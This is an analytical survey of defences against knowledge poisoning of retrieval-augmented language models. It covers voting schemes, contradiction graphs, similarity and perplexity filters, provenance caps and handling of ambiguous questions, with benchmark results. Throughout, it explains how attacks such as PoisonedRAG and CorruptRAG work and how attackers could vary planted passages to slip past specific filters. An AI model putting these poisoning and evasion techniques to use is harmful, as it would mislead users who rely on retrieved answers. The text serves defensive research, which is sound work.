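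Many real passages are only partly independent, so the targets need intermediate values. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* calculates such values for a simple case of three reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. The correlation in the table measures how strongly the reports tend to be right or wrong together.

| Correlation between the reports | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
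|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The paper also cites a formula by Clemen and Winkler for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If the errors have correlation ρ, then k estimates are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three estimates are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of estimates is worth more than 2. A reader trained towards such targets would still give some weight to a second passage, but an attacker would gain less from each additional one. This limit applies only if the reader recognises that the passages are related.

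The same paper tested the effect of treating related reports as pure copies. It gave four models an instruction to count each source only once, and compared their answers with the exact probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost perfectly. But when the reports from each source were independent, the rule raised their mean squared error by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Without the rule, their answers had been almost exactly right. The rule made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. The paper tested an instruction rather than training, but training a reader to count every source once would set the same target and teach it the same mistake.

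The models did well without the rule partly because the prompts stated how reliable and how closely related the reports were. Even so, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* finds that most models seem sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources, so training would have that sensitivity to build on.

News archives could supply realistic examples. In a sample of 200,000 articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. They labelled 150 of the linked pairs and found that the most common reasons for the match were that both outlets ran the same agency story or had the same owner. Their text-matching method found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Copies collected this way would be mostly near-verbatim, and a reader trained on them might learn to discount only matching text,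 so the training set also needs rewordings. Independent reports of the same event are harder to collect. Metales and colleagues also labelled 150 other pairs of articles that different outlets had published on the same day with a word in common in their titles, and only 8 pairs were independent reports of one event.

Training can also use information about where each passage came from, as long as an attacker can't forge it. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim. Attackers could easily exploit a reader that learned to trust statements of independence inside passages. In a test by Metales and colleagues, a false note that three copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance by any of the four judges, but the judges had not been trained to rely on such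 notes. It is safer for the system to supply source information from its own records, separately from the passage text.

Information about outlets can also help a model judge which sources are reliable, regardless of how many agree. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) adds background on media outlets, partly because models can't always filter out misleading passages when told to.

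No mixture of training data can teach a reader to detect that passages share an author if nothing in its input indicates it. Metales and colleagues likewise regard outlets that collude without copying one another as an unsolved problem.

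## Limiting the weight of one attacker's passages

Training changes how a reader weighs the passages it receives. An operator can also control how the passages reach the reader, even when only the model's developer can retrain it. One family of safeguards has the reader consider passages separately and then combines the answers, so that no passage can change how the reader understands another. The other family looks for passages that seem to have been made together, and removes them or counts them as one.

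### What a vote can guarantee

Suppose a reader is asked the same question ten times, each time with a different passage. It answers A six times, B twice, and gives no answer twice. The system returns A, the most common answer.

An attacker who wants the answer to be B and can replace m passages does best by replacing ones that support A. Each replacement takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so A still wins as long as 6 − m > 2 + m. A therefore survives one replacement but not two, which would tie the count at 4–4. In general, a lead of d votes survives any number of replacements below d/2. This limit holds whatever the planted passages contain, because each counts as only one vote.

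Most attackers add passages instead, and each addition pushes the lowest-ranked passage out of the top-k. If the two lowest-ranked passages are the ones that produced no answer, two planted passages replace them, the count becomes 6–4, and A still wins. A third planted passage pushes out one that did produce an answer, and if that answer was A, the count becomes 5–5.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a defence called RobustRAG on this reasoning. They tested it on 100 multiple-choice questions about the news, with ten Google results per question and the small open model Mistral-7B as the reader. Without an attack, the vote was right for 81% of questions. For 71%, they could prove that it would stay right whatever an attacker wrote in one added passage. The proven share was still above 50% with three added passages, and it was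 59% if the attacker could instead rewrite any one of the genuine passages.

The proof requires a lead, and real search results often provide only a small one. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) measured the share of Google results that contained the true answer word for word. It averaged 26% on RealtimeQA (the news questions), 31% on Natural Questions and 19% on TriviaQA, or two to three passages out of ten. A lead of three votes survives two planted passages if they displace only passages without an answer, but only one if they displace votes for the true answer. The lead is probably larger on multiple-choice questions, because a passage can point to one of the options without stating it exactly.

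### Combining free-text answers

Outside multiple choice, the system has to count "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" as the same vote. RobustRAG has two ways of doing this. The keyword version extracts the informative words from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each word, and prompts the reader to answer again from the most common words, without the passages. The decoding version builds a single answer token by token. At each step it adds up the next-token probabilities that the reader assigns given each passage, so each passage contributes between 0 and 1 to a token's total.

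The table shows how many questions the keyword version answered correctly with Mistral-7B. "Proven" means that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes.

| Condition | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71% | 61% |
| One planted passage in the style of PoisonedRAG | 72% | 64% |
| One added passage, proven | 38% | 26% |
| One rewritten passage, proven | 28% | 20% |

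The attack in the second row succeeded on 80% of RealtimeQA questions without RobustRAG and 15% with it, but it was not designed to defeat RobustRAG. Against an attacker who knows the method, accuracy could lie anywhere between the figures in the second and third rows, so only the third-row figure is safe to rely on.

The keyword version is vulnerable to coordinated passages. By default, it keeps any word that appears in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three of them, whichever is fewer. With ten answers, two planted passages that agree are enough to get a false word through. The reader model then receives the surviving words in alphabetical order without their counts, so nothing distinguishes a false name found in two answers from a true one found in six. A stricter threshold removes more planted words but also more genuine ones. With five planted passages out of ten, the proven accuracy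 fell to zero.

Reading passages separately should work well against CorruptRAG, which plants a single passage describing the true answer as outdated. That claim can change how the model interprets the other passages only if the model reads them together. In a vote among answers from ten separately read passages, it affects only one answer. Xiang and colleagues tested planted falsehoods and planted instructions but not this attack, so the advantage is inferred from the design and still needs to be tested.

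The same separation prevents the reader from making legitimate comparisons between passages. It can't detect that one passage is newer than the rest, so a vote will keep returning the old answer after a fact changes. It also can't combine facts from different passages, as HotpotQA questions require. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts and voting on each. On RealtimeQA with no attack, reading passages in groups of three restored the accuracy that the decoding version had lost. But one planted passage then spoils a whole group, and the proven accuracy fell. The defence took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

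### Asking the question in other ways

An attacker who fills the top-k results for one phrasing of a question may not have poisoned the pages that other phrasings retrieve. Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, used alternative queries to find more genuine passages. For example, if someone has vandalised Barack Obama's Wikipedia page, a question about his mother may still retrieve a page that gives his correct birthplace.

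Their system first answers the original question from 100 passages and counts how many contain its answer. If more than five do, confidence is high enough to keep the answer. Otherwise, GPT-3 writes about ten varied questions that should have the same answer, and the system retrieves 100 passages for each. It then takes a majority vote among the answers that pass the same test.

To simulate an attack, Weller and colleagues replaced the correct answer throughout the Wikipedia pages retrieved for the original question. They used only questions that the reader model had answered correctly beforehand. Poisoning a single page reduced one undefended reader's accuracy on Natural Questions from 100% to 50.1%. The defence raised accuracy at every level of poisoning, by up to 14 points on Natural Questions and 19.4 on TriviaQA (from 13.8% to 33.2% with 100 poisoned pages).

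This evidence is limited because pages that the original question did not retrieve stayed clean, so clean pages were always available for the new questions. An attacker can try to target other phrasings too, and Confundo lost little of its success when users reworded the questions. The confidence test also counts repetition as corroboration, so six planted passages with the same false answer could make the system confident enough to skip the other questions. Weller and colleagues add that the method is less effective for people and things that few pages mention, where g is small regardless of how the question is phrased.

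### The largest set of passages that agree

ReliabilityRAG also begins by answering from each passage separately, but it uses the answers to choose passages, which the reader then sees together:

1. The reader answers the question from each passage alone. The system drops passages that yield "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other.
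3. The system draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between any two whose answers contradict.
4. It finds the largest set of passages with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with higher-ranked passages.
5. The reader answers from that set.

If the contradiction model makes no mistakes, genuine passages agree with one another and contradict every planted one, so the largest consistent set is exactly the genuine passages whenever they are the majority. Shen and colleagues also proved that even if the model makes some mistakes, the chance that a planted passage gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth of them are planted and the error rates are low enough. The proof assumes that planted passages never contradict one another, so it covers coordinated ones. In simulations with imperfect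 contradiction checks, the method still worked with up to about three planted passages out of ten, or seven out of twenty.

These numbers refer to passages relevant to the question. If only three of ten retrieved passages state the true answer and the rest drop out at the first step, three planted passages are enough to tie with them.

The next table gives accuracy on the 100 RealtimeQA questions with one passage of false text among ten.

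| Reader and method | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 64% | 43% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG protected both readers and barely reduced their accuracy when there was no attack. The comparison may be slightly unfair to RobustRAG, which scored 71% without an attack when its own paper tested it with a Mistral-7B model, though that test used a different scoring method.

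With four of ten passages attacked, ReliabilityRAG was about 52% accurate on RealtimeQA and RobustRAG was 26% accurate. For this test, Shen and colleagues replaced every passage that lacked the true answer with a reworded copy of one that contained it. The six unattacked passages therefore all supported the true answer, which is rare in ordinary search results, and many of them repeated the same sources.

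The contradiction graph may contribute less than the design suggests. When Shen and colleagues randomised the graph by reversing each contradiction check with probability one half, accuracy under a planted instruction at rank 10 was still 51%, compared with 60% with the proper graph and 12% with no defence. With a random graph, the system still discards passages and its tie-break favours the top of the list, so it often removes the planted passage at the bottom anyway. That would not help against several planted passages near the top.

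Because the reader model sees the selected passages together, a passage that is harmless alone can still do harm when combined with others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write a passage that supports the true answer only when it is read alone. A check for outright contradictions might also miss small hints spread across several passages, as in Micro-Collaborative Poisoning.

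### Whether rank is a sign of reliability

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs of passages from the top 50, have the reader answer from each pair, and apply the graph to those answers. Each passage's chance of selection is 10% lower than that of the passage ranked just above it.

The method needs most pairs to be free of planted passages. If planted passages hold a share η of the total weight, a pair is clean with probability (1 − η)², which exceeds one half only if η is below about 29%. The top four places hold 35% of the weight, and the bottom 38 hold 28%. If all the other passages are genuine and relevant, an attacker therefore needs four places at the top or 39 at the bottom to break this condition.

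Shen and colleagues calculate that if planted passages have 10% of the weight, clean pairs will be the majority with a probability of about 98%. A passage at rank 1 of 50 has almost exactly that weight. But when they tested Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a planted passage at rank 1 was among the finally selected passages for 61.4% of questions, compared with 0.8% at rank 50. Accuracy fell from 72% without an attack to about 55%. Few of the genuine passages stated an answer, so the planted one had far more influence among those that did. Some of the selections were harmless, because a pair can include a planted passage and still yield the true answer.

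They also tried an attack on the contradiction check, in which the planted passage supports "A or B" instead of B. This raised the planted passage's selection rate at rank 1 from 61.4% to 72.4% but did not lower accuracy, because the reader usually gave the answer that the genuine passages supported.

Shen and colleagues trust rank because search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues do not, because attackers can manipulate rankings and timestamps. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of system. The top places are hard to reach in a web search engine that considers a site's authority. A retriever that compares vectors ranks passages by closeness to the question, and attackers write poisoned passages to be close to it, so preferring the top results favours the attacker. Even the ReliabilityRAG experiments used ranks from a model that scored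 relevance, and the researchers placed the planted passage at each rank by hand, so the results do not show how often an attacker could reach rank 1.

### Majorities among combinations of passages

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to answer from every passage. It forms all combinations of n passages from the top-k and turns each into a vector. It then searches for the smallest ball that is centred on one of these vectors and contains more than half of them. The reader model receives the combination at the centre as evidence, with more weight on passages closer to the question.

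The argument requires most combinations to contain no planted passage. Eight passages taken three at a time give 56 combinations. If one passage is planted, 35 combinations are clean, which is a majority, but if two are planted, only 20 are clean. This condition is stricter than requiring most of the eight passages to be clean, which would allow three planted ones.

Tan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 71% on MS-MARCO with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned. Whether their guarantee covers this poisoning rate depends on the number of retrieved passages and the size of the groups. If one of five passages is poisoned, 6 of the 10 possible pairs are clean, but if two of ten are poisoned, only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are clean, which is less than half.

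The guarantee limits how far planted passages can move the combined vector, but this does not ensure a correct answer, because two sentences that name different people as a company's founder can have very similar vectors. Tan and colleagues first state that their guarantee does not need clean and planted passages to be clearly separated in this vector space, but they later assume separability to ensure that the centre of the ball is clean. That assumption would be least likely to hold for coordinated passages that stay close to the genuine ones.

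### Separating passages inside the reader

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes Sparse Document Attention RAG, which keeps passages separate while the language model processes them. Ordinarily, the model interprets each token using all the text before it, including earlier passages. With this method, each token in a passage can use only earlier tokens from the same passage. The paper also considers an attacker who plants only one document, a case that defences built to find groups of planted documents cannot address.

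This stops a planted passage from altering how the model interprets the next one, but the model still draws on all the passages when it writes the answer. So three planted passages can outweigh two genuine ones, and the model can still read a claim that the usual answer is outdated.

Earlier results suggest that this kind of separation is not enough. Hong and colleagues' fusion-in-decoder reader also kept passages separate until it wrote the answer, but without its discriminator it lost about half its accuracy in their hardest setting. The newer method may do better with other models, but its separation would have to do more than change the stage at which the passages are combined.

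### The model's memory as another voice

An attacker who edits the collection cannot change what a model has already learned in training. *Astute RAG* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge as evidence alongside the retrieved passages. The model first generates passages about the question from what it learned in training, and determines how many to write. It labels these and the retrieved passages by source, groups the ones that agree, and discards those it classifies as irrelevant or unreliable, repeating this step if necessary. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and selects one based on the type of source, confirmation across sources, frequency, thoroughness and its own confidence.

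On a two-answer question, a memory that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds from the first section by 9, about as much as 2.6 independent passages that are each right 70% of the time. A memory that is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged.

Recent and obscure facts are therefore the weak point, and they are also where an attacker faces the fewest genuine passages. Xiang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B without any passages answered 30% of Natural Questions correctly but only 8% of RealtimeQA's news questions. Shen and colleagues' tests of Astute RAG with GPT-4o-mini show a matching pattern when one of ten passages is false:

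| Dataset | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 60% | 39% | 54% |
| Natural Questions | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 66% | 67% |

The planted passage lowered scores by no more than four points on the two datasets of mostly older facts, but by 21 points at rank 1 on the news questions. Astute RAG also scored 17 points lower than ordinary RAG on those questions before any attack, so a system that discounts unfamiliar facts can reject true passages as well as false ones.

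Several remembered passages come from the same memory, so they should count as one source. The method leaves the model to decide how to weigh them, and how to weigh frequency among retrieved passages. An attacker who plants several consistent passages may therefore gain on two of the criteria, frequency and apparent confirmation.

### Filters for passages that look alike

None of the methods described so far checks whether several votes come from one author. *TrustRAG* (2025) tries to detect this from the passages' vectors. Attackers write planted passages for the same question and the same answer, so their vectors tend to be closer together than those of genuine passages. TrustRAG sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters, treats an unusually dense one as suspicious, and then uses the model's own knowledge to resolve remaining conflicts. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also excludes documents that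 are too close to the centre of a cluster, on the grounds that poisoned texts often share phrasing or a template.

Genuine passages can be as similar to one another as an attacker's passages are. Ten pages that give the start date of a television season may all use nearly the same sentence, and near-copies were common in the news archive that Metales and colleagues sampled.

*CamoDocs* (2026) measured the damage from TrustRAG's filtering on NeoQA, a dataset of questions about invented events, which a model cannot answer from memory. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. Accuracy also fell at thresholds other than the default. Genuine documents about a single invented event probably resemble one another closely, and the model had no memory of the event to make up for their removal. Yet TrustRAG was also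 the strongest defence in that study against the attack, whose documents are designed to blend in, so an operator who looked only at the attack success rate would have chosen it.

Deleting a group of similar passages is riskier than counting it as one passage. Suppose three similar passages state the truth and one planted passage states a falsehood. Deleting the group leaves only the falsehood, while keeping one member ties the vote. An attacker could also exploit deletion by adding near-copies of a true passage until the filter deletes the original along with the copies.

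Attackers can also vary their passages so that they don't look like a group. The passages have to agree on the answer, but one can be a biography, another a news item and a third a list of questions and answers. Shen and colleagues raise this objection to TrustRAG, since attackers have good reason to make planted text resemble genuine text. CorruptRAG, AuthChain and ToxicRAG each plant a single passage, so a filter that looks for groups of similar passages has little to detect.

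Other filters examine each passage for signs of manipulation. RAGuard, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), retrieves more passages than usual and filters them by text similarity and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity helps detect the garbled strings that some attacks use to get their passages retrieved, but it is poor at detecting falsehoods in fluent prose, which a language model predicts as well as true statements.

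FilterRAG, from *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), has a smaller model answer the question from each passage. It then measures how dense the passage is in words related to the question and that answer. A poisoned passage has to match the question and support the attacker's answer in a short space, so its density may be high. This method can catch a poisoned passage even when it is the only one planted, but the opening sentence of a good encyclopedia entry is also dense in such words because it answers the obvious question. An attacker can lower the density by adding ordinary text, though this makes the passage somewhat less likely to be retrieved.

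Reported results are much better for some newer filters. *GuardRAG* (2026) removed at least 95% of planted documents on average and at most 10% of genuine ones. Under its PoisonedRAG setting, the average attack success rate was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. The rate stayed low when the number of planted documents among ten candidates rose from three to five, while several competing defences got substantially worse. This is a reason to test any filter at more than one level of poisoning. A low rate of false alarms on familiar datasets also needs checking on the operator's own collection, because *CamoDocs* found such a large loss on material the reader had never seen.

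### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Research on combining databases offers a better way to detect copying than measuring similarity. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava studied sources that give conflicting values for the same facts. They observed that a shared false value is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one. Accurate sources agree on the truth without any contact, but there are many ways to be wrong, so independent sources are unlikely to make the same error.

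In the four-answer example from the first section, each source is right with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks one of three wrong answers at random. Two independent sources both give the true answer 49% of the time and the same wrong answer 3% of the time. If one copies the other, these figures are 70% and 30%. A shared true answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.4, while a shared wrong answer multiplies them by 10, and two shared wrong answers by 100. As a result, true facts that everyone states in the same way cause few false alarms.

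In RAG, it is hard to know which answers are wrong, so a method like this has to estimate truth and copying together, and a single poisoned question gives it a poor starting estimate. If three planted passages outnumber two genuine ones and the system takes the majority answer as true, the genuine passages appear to share a mistake, which makes them look copied.

Each source in a database supplies many values, so errors on other facts can reveal which sources are related, but a retrieved passage supplies only a few values. An operator could instead compare whole websites, which might expose a network that republishes the same false stories for years. This would not expose an attacker who sets up a new site for each passage and surrounds one falsehood with accurate facts. The comparison also would not justify discarding a copied story, because a faithful copy of a reliable report is still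 evidence, though it adds none beyond the original.

### What proof of origin adds

Text comparison can suggest that two passages share an author, but it cannot rule out a shared author, because one person can write in two styles. A record of who published each passage that the attacker cannot forge can settle some of these uncertain cases. In a company, this record could be the login used to create a document. On the web, it could be a publisher's digital signature, which proves that the text came from the holder of a particular key.

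With such a record, the system can cap the number of top-k passages from any one origin. In the refund-policy example, a cap of one passage per login gives the employee at most one vote against three, no matter how many wiki pages they plant or how they vary the wording.

The cap should apply before the system selects the top-k, so that other passages can fill the places it frees. Some risk remains, since a single PoisonedRAG passage among four clean ones still succeeded about half the time. Enforcing the cap outside the reader is also safer than labeling the passages and relying on the model to discount them, because the model may overreact to the label, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

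Checking where passages come from helps less when an attacker can easily create many identities. In the open-web example, the attacker's pages were on 20 sites, so a limit of one passage per site would change nothing. A signature shows that the same key signed two pages, but not that two keys belong to different people. Douceur's result implies that someone has to vouch for that, and the system then depends on whoever does. If the operator could trace all 20 sites to one owner and cap that owner at one passage, the false answer would still tie with the answer in the single genuine passage.

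Verifying where a passage came from can also limit attacks that need only one passage. If a company accepts changes to its refund policy only from the department that sets it, a wiki page that declares the official policy outdated carries no authority, however persuasive it is. A reader can't tell from the text alone who is entitled to announce the change.

Verified publishers may still get a claim from the same source, such as a press release, and their signatures do not show this. To treat their articles as one piece of evidence, the system also needs information about where each publisher got the claim.

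## Telling poisoning from questions with several valid answers

Most of the safeguards in the previous section look for one answer and treat passages that disagree with it as mistakes or attacks. They can therefore discard correct answers to ambiguous questions.

Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan was born, and two retrieved passages give 1963 while one gives 1956. The 1956 passage may be about another Michael Jordan, a professor who works on machine learning, in which case both years are correct. Or an attacker may have planted it to spread a false birth year for the basketball player. Counting the passages that support each year can't distinguish these cases, because the split is two to one in both.

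A system that keeps only the most common answer drops the professor's answer, while one that reports every answer includes the planted one. Requiring at least two supporting passages removes a lone planted passage but also the professor's, and an attacker can meet the requirement by planting a second passage. ReliabilityRAG, which keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, would probably drop the professor's passage as well, because "1963" and "1956" look contradictory unless the answers specify whom they are about.

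### A test that combines ambiguity and false passages

Wang and colleagues built the RAMDocs dataset to test both problems together. They took 500 questions from AmbigDocs, an earlier dataset about people and things that share a name, and kept one to three valid answers for each. They searched the web for one to three passages that supported each answer, then added up to two false passages and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. They made each false passage by replacing the correct answer in a retrieved document with a plausible wrong one. On average, a question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 passages.

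A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no answer that comes only from a false passage. A system that finds each valid answer 80% of the time, independently, would find both answers to a two-answer question 64% of the time.

Each valid answer has one to three supporting passages, with an average of about 1.75, so at least about a quarter of valid answers have only one. A rule that requires two supporting passages would reject all of these.

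Wang and colleagues also tested each system on 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs, which have several valid answers but no false passages, and 1,000 from FaithEval, which have one correct answer and passages that disagree about it. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. "Plain prompting" means the model received all the passages at once.

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
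|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No passages | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| | Plain prompting | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No passages | 26.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| | Plain prompting | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No passages | 31.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
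| | Plain prompting | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG, which compares the passages with the model's own memory, shows the trade-off most clearly. With all three models, it scored higher than plain prompting when there was one correct answer and lower when there were several. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 13 points higher on FaithEval and 36.5 points lower on AmbigDocs, even though the model was instructed to give every correct answer. The model's memory may be part of the reason. Without passages, GPT-4o-mini gave a complete answer to only 1% of the AmbigDocs questions, so its memory probably favoured the best-known reading.

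MADAM-RAG, the researchers' own method, had the best RAMDocs score, 34.4. It beat plain prompting with the same model by nine questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. With Qwen, it won by 29 questions. Wang and colleagues evidently tested GPT-4o-mini on a smaller sample, since its 2.5% would be 12.5 questions out of 500. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may score much higher.

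RAMDocs mainly tests whether a system finds all the valid answers. Its questions have an average of 0.61 false passages and 3.84 passages that support a valid answer, so false passages are rarely the majority. A system could do well on RAMDocs and still fail against coordinated poisoning.

### Uneven support and added falsehoods

Two smaller experiments, each on 200 questions with two valid answers, separate the effects of ambiguity and falsehood. In one, Wang and colleagues used no false passages. They kept one passage for one valid answer and raised the number for the other from one to three. Plain prompting lost up to 8%, because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. (These losses are probably in percentage points, since the paper writes other differences that way.)

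In the other experiment, each valid answer had one supporting passage, and the researchers added one, two or three passages promoting a false answer. Accuracy fell 46% for both plain prompting and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy but stayed ahead of both at every level of poisoning. Unlike the PoisonedRAG experiments, this one kept all the genuine passages, so the losses can't have come from false passages displacing genuine ones.

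The two losses measure different kinds of failure. When one valid answer has more support, a response fails only if it omits the other. When false passages are present, a response also fails if it lists both valid answers and adds the false one. Some of the 46% may therefore come from responses that listed every answer in the passages, which is what a user would want if all the answers were valid.

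### One agent per passage

MADAM-RAG tries to keep valid minority answers while rejecting false ones, by having copies of a language model debate the passages:

1. Each passage goes to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers the question from that passage alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the agents' answers and explanations. It lists the answers it considers valid and gives its reasons.
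3. Each agent reads the aggregator's response along with its own passage, and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator's last response is the final answer.

The professor's passage has its own agent, so the more numerous passages about the player can't keep its answer out of the first round. With ten passages and three rounds, the debate needs up to 33 model calls, compared with one for ordinary RAG.

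Most of the benefit on RAMDocs came in the first round. With Llama 3.3 70B, 67.4% of the listed answers were correct after one round and 68.6% after three, while the share of valid answers found fell slightly. Further rounds helped more on FaithEval, where accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.1%.

The debate gives the aggregator no independent way to check which passage is true. Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with four passages. Two give the player's birth year, one as 1963 and the other as 1998. A third gives the professor's birth year as 1956, and the fourth gives no birth year but mentions that the player won a college championship in 1982. The aggregator correctly rejects 1998, which the championship passage is enough to refute, but that passage wouldn't refute a false birth year of 1965. To choose between 1963 and 1965, the aggregator would have to rely on its memory or on how many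 passages gave each year.

Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that datasets like RAMDocs alter public facts, so models can settle conflicts from memory. They built a test, DRQA, from 568 invented facts about companies. For each question, one document gives the current answer, and the others are false, outdated or irrelevant. Without documents, none of three small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, answered any question. When the models read all the documents together, they answered 11% to 18% correctly with five documents and 7% to 11% with ten.

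These scores can't be compared with the RAMDocs scores to measure how much memory contributes, because the models were much smaller and only one document per question was correct. Li and colleagues raised the best score to 21.5% by giving more influence to documents that the model judged sufficient to answer the question. That mostly helps against irrelevant documents, because a planted passage is written to answer the question and so also appears sufficient.

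### MADAM-RAG under attack

Korn (2026, *Architecture Matters*) tested a reimplementation of MADAM-RAG against poisoning, using GPT-5-mini and 921 Natural Questions queries with ten retrieved passages each. With no attack, the reimplementation answered 56.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.0% for ordinary RAG with the same model. It gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions, usually because it presented several possibilities without choosing one. A method designed to preserve several valid answers may preserve too many when a question has only one valid answer.

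For each question, Korn then planted one reworded CorruptRAG passage, which describes the true answer as outdated. The attack succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that ordinary RAG had answered correctly without an attack, and on 45.5% of those that MADAM-RAG had. This fits the earlier suggestion that reading passages separately limits such an attack, though the two percentages cover different sets of questions. Separate reading helped little against an ordinary false passage that made no claim about outdated sources. When the retriever returned that passage, it succeeded on 49.3% of the questions that ordinary RAG had originally answered correctly and 44.7% of those that MADAM-RAG had.

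A system that could search again did better than MADAM-RAG against the ordinary false passage, which succeeded only 14.9% of the time. The CorruptRAG passage succeeded 43.8% of the time, about as often as it did against MADAM-RAG. Searching again can find more genuine passages, whereas a debate is limited to the passages already retrieved.

Korn's version may not represent the original fairly. Its agents read one another's full responses between rounds instead of the aggregator's summary, and without an attack its accuracy was far lower than expected of a working system.

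Korn also excluded 229 questions, about a fifth of the candidates, because the "false" answer chosen for the attack turned out to be valid. GPT-5-mini judged the answers using web search, and nobody reviewed its judgements by hand. If the share is roughly right, poisoning experiments that skip this check may count many correct answers as successful attacks.

### Grouping passages before counting them

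Votes make sense only among passages that answer the same question. A system can therefore sort passages by what they are about before it compares their answers:

1. From each passage, extract the answer together with the person, place, date or definition it applies to.
2. Group the passages that are about the same thing, using details other than the answer, such as a person's occupation or employer.
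3. Within each group, count at most one passage per known origin, and compare the answers.
4. If a group still has no clear answer, report that its sources conflict.
5. Give one answer per group, labelled with what it refers to. Don't compare the sizes of the groups.

The system should not use the answer itself to form the groups. Otherwise it could treat a passage that gives a false birth year for the player as evidence of another Michael Jordan, and report the false year as a valid answer.

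Now suppose that, of six passages, two give 1963 for the player, one gives 1956 for the professor, and three planted ones give 1998. The table shows the output of several rules when the planted passages are absent, when they are about the player, and when they are about a third Michael Jordan the attacker invented. The correct output in all three cases is 1963 and 1956.

| Rule | No attack | 1998 for the player | 1998 for an invented person |
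|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 1963 | 1998 | 1998 |
| Answers with at least two passages | 1963 | 1963, 1998 | 1963, 1998 |
| Every answer | 1963, 1956 | 1963, 1956, 1998 | 1963, 1956, 1998 |
| Group by person, then take the majority | 1963, 1956 | 1998, 1956 | 1963, 1956, 1998 |
| Group by person, with one vote per origin | 1963, 1956 | 1963, 1956 | 1963, 1956, 1998 |

Grouping preserves the professor's answer, 1956, in every case. But when the planted passages are about the player, his group has three votes for 1998 and two for 1963, the same split as in the first section, and grouping doesn't protect against a false majority within a group. The last rule restores 1963 only if the operator can trace the three planted passages to one origin and the two genuine ones to separate origins.

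Grouping also makes readings with few genuine passages easier to attack. The professor's group has one genuine passage, so two planted passages about him can outvote it. A system that ignored minority answers would never mention him, so an attacker would gain nothing by targeting him.

No rule in the table both rejects the invented person and keeps the professor. The planted passages contradict nothing, since a third Michael Jordan could well have been born in 1998. One planted passage would be enough, because the professor's answer is also supported by only one passage.

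A label limits the damage in this example because the user still learns that the player was born in 1963. It gives less protection when the invented reading seems to apply to the user. A planted page could describe a separate refund policy for online orders, and most customers would assume it covered them.

The system could look for independent signs that a person or policy exists, such as pages from other origins that mention the person or policy without answering the question. Real but obscure people may have no such pages either, in which case the system can report the answer and add that it comes from a single source. The problem is easier in a company collection, because the department that sets refund policies can confirm how many there are.

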